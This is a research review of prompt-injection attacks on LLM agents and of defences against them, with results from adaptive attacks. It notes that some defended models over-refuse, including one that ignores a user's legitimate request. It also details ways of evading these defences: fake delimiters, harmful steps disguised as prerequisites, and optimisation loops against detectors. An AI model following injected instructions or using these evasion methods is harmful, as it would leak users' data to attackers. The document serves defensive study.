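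- With JSON alone, one agent reads the email, writes a structured summary and can still send messages. It followed 92 of the attacks, or 14.18%.
- With isolation alone, a reader agent that can't send messages writes an ordinary summary for an actor agent that can. Two attacks succeeded, or 0.31%.
- With both, the reader writes the summary in JSON. No attack succeeded.

Isolation clearly mattered more. The last two results differ by only two attacks, so they are weak evidence of what JSON adds once the agents are separate. The reductions may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose attacks that had worked once, and some would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

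JSON gives limited protection because it controls where text goes but not what it means. A program can check that the "body summary" field exists and contains text, but that text may still be a request. Cheng and Tsao's format also has an "action items" field, where an accurate summary of a malicious email might list what the attacker wants done. With both defences in place, 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected content.

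Limiting a field to a few fixed values restricts what an attacker can pass through it. If the only possible answers about a hotel are "quiet" and "noisy", a malicious reviewer can make the answer wrong but can't ask for a passport number. A free-text field can still contain anything the reviewer could have written on the page. Some designs for browsing agents therefore use typed answers to keep page text away from the acting model.

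Cheng and Tsao describe isolation as a hard constraint that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. This is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending messages. But the actor has one, and it reads summaries that often contain the injection, so the defence still depends on the actor not following them. The contest attacks weren't written to survive a summary, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test any that were. The users' tasks also involved reading emails, not sending them. An AI travel agent that must act on what it has read would be a harder case. The researchers also don't report how many ordinary tasks their agents could complete.

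### The cleaner reads the attack too

An LLM that cleans a page has the same weakness as the agent it protects, because the attacker's text can influence it too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe one successful attack in which the page contained an obvious injection and a second request labelled as coming from a verified user. The Sanitizer removed the obvious injection but kept the second request, with the explanation that it looked legitimate.

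In another example, a traveller wanted a particular hotel in Paris if its rating was high enough, and an attacker had hidden an instruction in the reviews using an unusual script. The Sanitizer recognised the script as a possible danger but translated it into plain English instead of deleting it, and the agent then booked the attacker's hotel. The researchers tried several other encodings, and the Sanitizer caught most of the ones the system could process.

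They address the general problem by giving the Sanitizer few privileges. It can't call tools, so an attacker who fools it must also get the injection through to the agent. They also suggest that the Sanitizer depends less on familiar phrases than PromptArmor does, because it rewrites the whole output.

Das and colleagues go further and use a cleaner that can't follow instructions. Their tagger only assigns labels, so an attacker can't simply command it to let a passage through. GPT-4, by contrast, left an injection unmarked when the text included an instruction to skip anything between certain tags. This resistance to commands is a good reason to use a small tagger, but an attacker can still look for wording that it fails to recognise.

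To test CommandSans against human attackers, Das and colleagues invited experts to attack an email agent. The attackers had the source code and could see which words CommandSans deleted, but they didn't have the trained model. Their success rate was 34.4% without the defence and 2.8% with it. Some attacks broke up words with punctuation so that the tagger missed them. The researchers fixed this by training CommandSans\* on text with random characters added.

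One attack rephrased the command as a set of compliance rules and worked against both versions. The researchers acknowledge this limitation of looking for instructions. They report an attack success rate of 1.7% for CommandSans\*, but they trained it after the contest, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

Attackers can also get past extraction by supplying false data in the expected format. In an example of this data-flow attack from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and a poisoned record gives the attacker's address as the doctor's. ParseData and CheckTool both let the address through because it has the right format and the agent calls the right tool. A false review on the hotel page about how quiet the rooms are would have the same advantage.

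### Instructions the user wants followed

Recipes, setup guides and to-do lists consist largely of instructions, so a cleaner that deletes all instructions can make the agent useless for tasks that depend on them. To avoid this, the cleaner must distinguish safe instructions from unsafe ones.

The Sanitizer is meant to keep instructions that relate to the user's task. It should therefore preserve a recipe when the user asked for one, and the hotel's note about late arrivals. But it might also preserve the passport request, which is presented as a required step in the reservation. The Sanitizer can also flag or remove harmless content. In one case it flagged an ordinary bill as unsafe, and in another it deleted the user's own bank account number because it didn't match the landlord's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no false positives in their statistical analysis, which is hard to reconcile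 with these examples, although the examples used a differently worded prompt.

CommandSans instead classifies text by whom it addresses. Its labelling instructions include a person's to-do list followed by an injection, and tell GPT-4 to mark only the injection. The tagger should likewise keep a recipe or the hotel's note to its guests, because both address people. The rule works less well for a setup guide written for AI agents, which the tagger should delete even if the user wants the agent to follow it. An attacker can also address a malicious request to "all guests" and hope that the agent acts on it for the traveller.

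ParseData avoids this question when the agent needs only a few values. But if the useful information is itself an instruction, the agent has to know to ask for it. For example, the agent has no particular reason to expect a box for late arrivals before it opens the hotel page.

*CausalArmor* waits until the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message, and then measures what led to it. A smaller model estimates the probability of that action *Y* given the whole context *C*, and again with one part *X* removed:

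Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

A large Δ means that this part made the action much more likely. The software divides each score by the length of the action and compares the user's request, *U*, with each tool result, *S*. It cleans a result when

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ

where τ is a margin set by the developer. At zero, the software intervenes only if a tool result contributed more than the request did. A higher margin makes it intervene more often.

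The cleaner then receives both the request and the proposed action, which should help it separate an injection from information the agent needs. The software also hides the agent's later reasoning, which may already repeat the attacker's argument, and prompts the agent for a new action. *CausalArmor* reports near-zero attack success on *AgentDojo* and another benchmark, with speed and utility close to those of an undefended agent.

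The passport request should stand out in this test, because nothing the traveller asked for explains an email to that address. Entering a late arrival time could also stand out, since only the hotel's note calls for it. The cleaner would then have to decide whether the note is legitimate. It would have more context than the Sanitizer has, but it still couldn't be certain.

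## Can training make a model keep instructions and data apart?

A cleaner can miss an injection. Training-based defences instead leave the text in place and change the acting model. The software marks which part of the input is data, and fine-tuning (further training) teaches the model to take instructions only from the rest. This combines the two families of defence, because the mark is structural and the model learns a rule about what it means.

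### Ranking the sources

OpenAI published the best-known scheme of this kind. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own output, and finally tool output, including web pages.

A model should sometimes follow lower-ranked instructions. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and a demand for a car at one dollar is misaligned. The model should follow the first and ignore the second, or refuse if it can't proceed while ignoring it.

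The researchers built training examples in two ways:

- For aligned instructions, a model writes a request with several parts, such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and splits it up. The parts go to different levels of the ranking, and the model learns to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For misaligned instructions, the model learns to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen them.

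For simple text tasks, they obtained those answers by temporarily adding a rule to the prompt against following instructions in the text. They used GPT-4 to discard cases where the injection had worked anyway, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the rule in the prompt, which built the rule into the model's weights. For browsing, they trained an attacker model to write injections that misled the browsing model. They then put these injections into search results and trained the browsing model to give its original answer.

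In the browsing examples, every instruction on a web page counts as misaligned. The paper's own definition is looser, and under it a "click here" link to a sports score is an aligned instruction. A model that learned the browsing examples perfectly would ignore both the hotel's late-arrival note and the passport request.

Training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% in the main tests, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. The gain was up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. A system message that explained the ranking helped much less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two test sets designed to resemble attacks. OpenAI did not share the training data, so other groups had to build their own.

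### StruQ's reserved boundary

A few months earlier, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, had published a simpler scheme with two levels, prompt and data. (Sizhe Chen, the lead author, also led the work on SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign below, but not the 2024 comparison of prompts described earlier.)

StruQ's front end receives the prompt and the data separately and joins them in a fixed format, with reserved tokens as delimiters. A filter deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and any pair of hash marks, which resemble the delimiters of an older format. The filter repeats until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into a new one.

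The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples, each with a prompt *p*, a desired response *r* and, in some cases, data *d*. They left a random half unchanged. Where an example in the other half had data, they added the prompt *p*′ and data *d*′ of a second example to it, but kept the first one's response as the target:

(*p*, *d* + *p*′ + *d*′) → *r*

In half of these attacked examples, a fake response to *p* and fake delimiters come before the second prompt, so that the first task seems finished.

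The injected prompts come from the same pool as the genuine ones, so the model has to learn to tell them apart by location, not content. An earlier defence, published with the BIPIA benchmark, used training injections that looked different from genuine prompts. When Chen and colleagues tested it, a simple "ignore previous instructions" attack still succeeded in 54% of cases. They suspect the model had partly learned to ignore a certain kind of instruction wherever it appeared.

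The StruQ paper tested its defence on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B with 208 short texts, each containing an instruction to print a fixed phrase. An attack that used the genuine delimiters to fake a turn succeeded in 96% of cases on both undefended models and in none with StruQ. On Llama-7B, prompt defences did much worse than StruQ. The attack's success rate was 83% with a warning, 85% with plain delimiters, and 39% when the task was restated after the data. StruQ barely affected the models' utility.

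The filter catches only exact delimiters and double hash marks, so the researchers also attacked StruQ with nine altered versions of the delimiters. These changed the number of hash marks, the capitals, the spacing or the punctuation, introduced a typo, or replaced a word with one that has a similar vector. The attacks succeeded in 61% to 93% of cases on the undefended models and in at most 1% with StruQ. Eight of the nine versions got past the filter, so the training must have stopped those attacks.

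This result is more encouraging than the one for escaping alone, where Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens that restored most of a forged turn's effect. But they searched more than a hundred spellings per model, while this test used nine written by hand. Automated searches that rewrote the whole injection were also far more successful against StruQ.

### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

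StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely. If *x* is an input with an injection in it and *y*₊ is the answer to the genuine instruction, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*)

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this leaves out half of the goal. A language model has so many possible answers that making *y*₊ more likely may hardly affect the probability of *y*₋, the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed to fit models to human preferences:

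L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it.
- The first fraction therefore measures how much more likely the right answer has become, and the second does the same for the attacker's answer.
- β, which the researchers set to 0.1, scales the difference between the two logarithms. A smaller β lets the model move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.
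- σ turns the scaled difference into a number between 0 and 1. Taking −log of that number gives a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the right answer pulls ahead.

Before training, both fractions equal 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves the right answer as likely as before and makes the attacker's answer *e*⁵⁰ times less likely, the scaled difference becomes 5 and the loss falls to about 0.007. The loss uses the frozen copy because training on the plain difference between the two log probabilities tends to produce a model that writes incoherently.

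The training pairs need no human labelling. The injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset, and that example's answer serves as *y*₋.

On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the attacker's answer to −140, and SecAlign lowered it to −300. On Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest computer-optimised attacks in the paper succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, but only 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign. Utility did not fall. As in the StruQ tests, however, the model only had to follow one instruction about one text, and the attacker only wanted it to print a fixed phrase.

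### An agent that ignored its user

These tests missed how badly SecAlign can impair an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B and ran it as an agent on *AgentDojo*. No attacks succeeded, but utility, the share of tasks the agent completed, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

The researchers traced much of the problem to SecAlign's training examples, which always put the injection at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In *AgentDojo*, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system prompt, so the model ignored the user. A model trained this way returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

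Meta-SecAlign changes SecAlign's training in two ways. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, and it has the undefended model write both training answers, *y*₊ from the input without the injection and *y*₋ from the injected instruction alone. SecAlign had used answers from an old OpenAI model, so its training also pushed the model towards the OpenAI model's style.

Both changes helped. When the model wrote its own training answers, varying the position raised *AgentDojo* utility from 15.5% to 84.5%. With these answers, 0.5% of *InjecAgent* attacks succeeded, compared with 28.5% when GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-5 is the stronger model, but its answers were less effective, probably because training on them had to change the model's style as well as its behaviour.

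The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B against fixed attacks.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDojo* utility, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| *AgentDojo* utility under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| *AgentDojo* ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| *InjecAgent* ASR | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| *WASP* utility, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| *WASP* intermediate ASR | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
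| *WASP* end-to-end ASR | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

*WASP* is the closest of these to the hotel case because its agent works on web pages. The agent's small loss of utility was one task out of 37. The drop in end-to-end attack success means little, since the undefended agent completed the attacker's goal in only 2 of 84 cases. The intermediate rate, which fell from 17 cases to 1, is more informative.

In the *AgentDojo* and *InjecAgent* runs, the software also repeated the user's request after the tool output (sandwiching) for all three models. Those rows therefore show the effect of adding training to sandwiching, though Chen and colleagues report that runs without sandwiching support the same conclusion.

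The jump in *AgentDojo* utility is specific to this model. The undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop, and the researchers can't explain why the training fixed this. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6% and attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%, which is probably a more typical tradeoff.

The training set has about 19,000 ordinary text tasks and no tool calls, so the model applied what it learned from text to agent tasks it was not trained on. It also got better at treating commands as text, rewriting them without carrying them out 78.9% of the time when asked, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

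The defence depends on the software separating trusted inputs from untrusted ones. It doesn't help an agent decide which instructions *within* the data to follow, so the late-arrival note remains a problem. Chen and colleagues trained only on text, so their work doesn't cover agents that read screenshots. They also did not test attacks spread over several pages, and they acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still defeat the model.

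An agent that never obeyed instructions in a web page could still rely on false information from the page in its tool calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats separating instructions from data as only part of the solution.

### Roles learned through shortcuts

Ignoring the last instruction is an example of shortcut learning. A model can do well in training by relying on some feature that usually accompanies a role, without learning the role itself. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models relied on two such features in controlled experiments with a trusted system role and an untrusted user role: the type of task and how close the text was to the start of the input. If the system prompt always comes first, a model that obeys the earliest text will appear to respect roles.

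Extra training examples can remove a known shortcut, but *The Illusion of Role Separation* argues that developers would then have to keep finding and patching new ones. The paper instead proposes changing the position IDs, which mark each token's place in the sequence, so that they also help the model distinguish the roles. This substantially improved separation in the paper's experiments, but they were not designed as a full test against prompt injection.

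Meta-SecAlign might have replaced one position shortcut with another, since its training injections are all at the start or end of the data. To check, Chen and colleagues placed two to ten injections with the same goal inside each of about 11,000 news articles. The attack success rate was 52.9% on the undefended model and 0.0% on Meta-SecAlign. This makes a simple position rule unlikely but doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

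Writing style may affect whether a model keeps instructions and data apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to text. It found that the model treats text written like a user's message as a user's message even when it is labelled as tool output, and that the degree of this confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed. Other cues can therefore override role labels even in models trained to use them.

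Training a model to rely on labels also makes a forged label more useful to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that correct labelling becomes a security requirement, because the model gives more weight to whatever appears under a privileged label. It adds that ordinary chat data has the same effect, since models in that data usually obey the system prompt. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models favour reserved markers more strongly than their base versions do. Developers who train a model to respect roles therefore have more reason to escape role markers properly.

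### A different vector for data

Role markers appear only where one part of the input meets the next, so most of the text on a long web page is far from the nearest marker. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the signal fades over that distance. Their method, ISE, instead labels every token with its role.

Normally the word "send" has the same input vector, or embedding, in the traveller's request as in a guest review. ISE adds a second vector that depends on the source:

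input vector = E(token) + S(source)

During fine-tuning, the model learns a vector for each of four sources: system, user, data and the model's own output. Wu and colleagues tested ISE mainly on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They reported average robustness gains of up to 15.75% on a benchmark based on StruQ's and up to 18.68% on one based on the instruction hierarchy.

*ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens alone. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

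(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The rotation is fixed, so the model only has to learn how to use it. The software decides which tokens to rotate, and no delimiter on a web page can change that. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 ordinary examples without attacks, to measure the effect of the architecture by itself.

They tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either with the genuine instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with a standard model that had special delimiters and an explanatory prompt.

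Rotation reduced average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on BIPIA's text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on its code tasks. The reduction was smaller on attacks modelled on StruQ's tests, from 45.6% to 28.1% on one group and from 45% to 36% on another. Those rates would be far too high for an agent with access to someone's passport number. Rotation might do more in combination with training on attacks, which was deliberately left out of these experiments.

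In the same experiments, ISE did hardly better than the standard model on any of the four sets. Wu and colleagues had reported clear gains even without attacks in the training data, so whether the training data included attacks doesn't explain the conflict. The two groups used different models and data, and either difference could explain it.

ASIDE's injection tests and ISE's experiments used single-turn tasks. SecAlign also looked harmless in such tests but later failed when used as an agent, so there is not yet evidence that either embedding method would suit a browsing agent.

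*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that training can't perfectly prevent prompt injection while instructions and data share embeddings. The proof gives three reasons: the model can't reliably recover where a token came from, untrusted text enters the same attention computations as the instructions, and a finite training set can't cover the endless ways of wording one request. Separate embeddings address only the first. The proof doesn't include an estimate of how often attacks would succeed.

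### Recent training methods

Much of the work in 2026 concerns better training examples. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes two difficulties in training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The model may break the hierarchy simply because it failed to follow a hard instruction, and it can learn to pass by refusing too much. The paper's dataset uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and an attacker generates new adversarial examples during training.

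This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, with little loss of ability. The model also reached the ceiling of an internal test that used static prompt injection attacks on agents, so the test can no longer measure gains from further training.

Two other papers change how training represents conflicts between instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce an exact right answer and an exact wrong one for preference training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of authority and builds the severity of a violation into the DPO loss.

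StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train on simple injections written in advance. *SecPO* (2026) searches for stronger ones as the model learns. At each step of the search, an attacker model proposes several injections for every training example, the model being trained responds to them, and a judge model scores how well each injection worked. The model then trains on the highest-scoring injection for each example, again using a right and a wrong answer.

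For Llama-3.1-8B, this took 18 hours on 16 processors, or 288 processor-hours. Meta-SecAlign needs at most 4 processor-hours for a model of the same size, although on a slightly older chip. *SecPO* also comes with a fixed set of the injections it found, so other developers can train on them without repeating the search.

*SecOPD* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from feedback on the individual tokens of its own answers. This feedback is more detailed than a preference between two whole answers. On *AgentDojo*, attacks succeeded at similar rates against SecOPD (4.7%) and Meta-SecAlign (5.5%), but SecOPD does far better against an attack that adapts to the model.

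## What happens to these defences when the attacker adapts to them?

Most of the low attack success rates reported so far come from attack texts written without regard to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked twelve published defences with methods fitted to each one. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

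### Why testers assume the attacker knows the defence

A developer must choose a defence before releasing a product, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Testers therefore have good reason to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the design.

For years, researchers published defences against images slightly altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, and others regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language models worse than the testing of image classifiers was a decade ago, because many papers just reuse a fixed list of old attacks.

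*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the system repeatedly and improves the injected text after each reply. An attacker can be either one without the other, and the strongest tests combine both.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nearly all adaptive attacks run the same loop:

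1. Propose one or more injection texts.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method or the pool of texts that produces new proposals, and start again.

Gradient methods need the model's weights. Suppose the attacker adds a string of extra tokens *S* to the instruction *I*, and wants the model's reply to begin with a certain tool call. The program then looks for the *S* that makes this loss as small as possible:

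L = −log P(tool call | prompt containing *I* and *S*)

The program uses the gradient of L to pick candidate token swaps, tries many of them and keeps the best. The gradient is only a rough guide, because a token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and used one against a single defence.

With reinforcement learning, the attacker trains a language model to write injections. In their version, the model proposes a text, sees the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It goes through 32 such sessions for each case. Training then compares the sessions with one another. If *r* is a session's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, its advantage is

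A = (*r* − μ) / σ

and training makes texts with a positive A more likely. The attacker has to watch for scores that don't reflect real success. Against StruQ, the model learned to repeat the desired phrase many times, which raised its score without showing any weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Search methods improve a pool of attack texts without changing the attacker's model. In one such attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a yes or no wouldn't show whether failed attempts were getting closer to success. The program grouped the texts by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that near-copies of one idea couldn't fill the pool. The program could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario.

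People can run the loop too. In an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote injections for *AgentDojo* tasks and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

### Twelve defences under attack

Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks. The table gives results for most of the ten on 80 cases from *AgentDojo*'s Slack, travel and workspace suites. "Fixed" refers to the benchmark's "important message" attack, and "search" means the share of cases in which the search program found a text that worked.

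| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Meta-SecAlign, fixed | Meta-SecAlign, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 75% |
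| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 71% |

In the rise from 1% to above 95% mentioned earlier for spotlighting and sandwiching, the 1% is for spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack.

Models trained to resist injection did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on *AgentDojo*, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried, mostly by using text written to look like a system prompt. Such text needs no delimiters, so StruQ's filter doesn't catch it.

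The attacker could see each detector's confidence score. PIGuard performed best on Gemini, at 71%, but it lowered the agent's utility from 74% to 39%. The researchers still see some value in detectors as a barrier to unsophisticated attacks.

MELON and Data Sentinel both depend on a test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the tool output. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the page probably prompted it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search for injections succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about this check. An attacker who had read the MELON paper reached 95% by writing injections that applied only when the agent was doing the user's real task.

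Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data, and treats failure to do so as a sign of injection. An adaptive attack redefined the user's task instead of replacing it. For example, it got a model that was judging sentiment to label spam by claiming that sentiment was a clue to spam, and it evaded the detector every time.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures don't show which defence is best. They followed each original paper's benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. The *AgentDojo* rows are easier to compare because they share the same cases, but the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

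GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the pattern. The fixed attack never worked on it, and spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that defences in the prompt add no protection to an undefended model. They expect a larger search budget to overcome GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

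### A harmful step that seems necessary

A common way past sandwiching was to present the harmful action as a prerequisite of the user's task, as in the passport request. In one case, the attacker injected a claim that the agent had to complete an access procedure before continuing, and the procedure consisted of the attacker's tool calls. Reminding the agent of its task doesn't rule out such a step. To reject the step, the agent has to either disregard the claim because of who wrote it or know what the task really requires.

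The same disguise works on detectors. Many of the successful texts read like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy requires a log entry for each change. A detector strict enough to block them would also block genuine messages like these.

### People did better than the search program

Contestants beat all 40 challenges in the contest. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching, 69 against MELON, and at least 123 against the detectors.

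Human contestants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75%, better than the search, and two did worse.

Submissions succeeded more often against some defences than against no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. On Grok 4, 2.7% succeeded with spotlighting and 10.9% without it. Each comparison covers one pair of tasks and contestants of very different skill, so both results are weak evidence of spotlighting's average effect.

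### Gradient attacks on small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier broken several of these defences in agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they attacked eight defences on 100 *InjecAgent* cases. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker had full access to the weights of both the agent and its defences.

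The researchers changed the gradient attack to suit each defence:

- Against warnings, delimiters, sandwiching and fine-tuning, they optimised the extra string with the defence in place.
- Against detectors, they minimised α L(attack) + (1 − α) L(detect), where the second loss falls as the detector becomes surer that the text is harmless and α sets the balance between the two.
- Against a filter that blocks improbable text, they used a method that builds more readable strings.
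- Against paraphrasing, they added a second string that induces the paraphraser to reproduce the rest of the attack.

Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. The original attacks had succeeded against the Vicuna-7B agent in 56% of cases with no defence and in 12% after the agent was fine-tuned to resist injections. Against the Llama agent, the original rate was 9%. A detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Llama.

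The paper shows that a defence can look strong against a weak attack and fail once the attacker adds an optimised string to the same attack. The results are weak evidence about commercial agents, because attackers normally don't have their weights. The paper also doesn't measure utility, and its Llama tests leave out delimiters and sandwiching.

### The same prompts before and after adaptation

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of adaptation more directly. In its main comparison, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation that contains an injection. The user's passport number appears earlier in the conversation, and the attack succeeds if Gemini copies it into the calendar event, where the attacker can read it.

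The attacker doesn't know the conversation in advance, so one text has to work across many. If A(*x*, *c*) is 1 when text *x* succeeds in conversation *c* and 0 otherwise, the attacker looks for the *x* with the highest average over *N* practice conversations:

(1/*N*) Σ A(*x*, *c*ᵢ)

The researchers then measured its success on 500 new conversations. They used three attack programs. In Actor-Critic, one model writes texts and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to work. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) branches from promising texts and drops poor ones. Unlike the other two, it doesn't need the model's output probabilities.

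The researchers first attacked each defence with texts that the programs had optimised against an undefended Gemini. They then ran the programs again with that defence in place. The table gives the success rate before and after this adaptation.

| Defence in the prompt | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks, before the data | 46.2% → 59.8% | 34.4% → 66.6% | 67.6% → 98.4% |
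| Spotlighting | 18.0% → 82.4% | 13.0% → 64.8% | 75.2% → 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 53.0% → 31.2% | 17.6% → 4.8% | 77.4% → 95.2% |
| Warning, after the data | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.2% → 10.8% |

Spotlighting lost most of its effect against two of the programs and had never stopped TAP. The version tested put control tokens throughout the untrusted text, so it was closer to datamarking than to the delimiters in most other tests. Datamarking therefore seems to have the same weakness. Neither this study nor the twelve-defence one tested Base64 encoding as a defence.

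Attacks sometimes became less effective after being adapted to a defence, as with paraphrasing. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attack program a noisy signal to learn from, even though they are not hard to beat. An attacker can always go back to the text used before adaptation, so the higher of the two attack success rates, with and without adaptation, is the fairer measure of a defence.

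The warning did far better than the other prompts. The researchers attribute this mainly to its position after the data, which fits the earlier evidence that a late reminder works better than an early rule. But the warning also forbids revealing the private information that the attacker wanted, and the researchers expect that it suits this simple test too well. A travel agent with the same warning might refuse to give the hotel the details it needs for the reservation.

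One detector also held up, and no attack got past it more than 3.0% of the time. It checks whether the agent's response makes sense given only the user's request. The attacker can't give it instructions directly, because it never receives the page's text. But it could block useful actions when the reason for them appears only on the page, such as entering a late arrival time.

The same team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Texts optimised against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. When TAP adapted to Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 53.6% of the time through email, which the training had covered, and 94.6% through the calendar, which it had not. Beam Search almost stopped working through either tool. Adding the warning cut TAP's success rate through the calendar to 6.2%.

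### Stronger models and stronger attackers in 2026

Newer models resist better, but stronger attackers can still get through. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used sixteen agents that searched for attacks together, sharing notes and their best attempts. Each agent could test twenty texts per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so a model couldn't resist just by recognising that the action was dangerous.

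The table gives the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded when it ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
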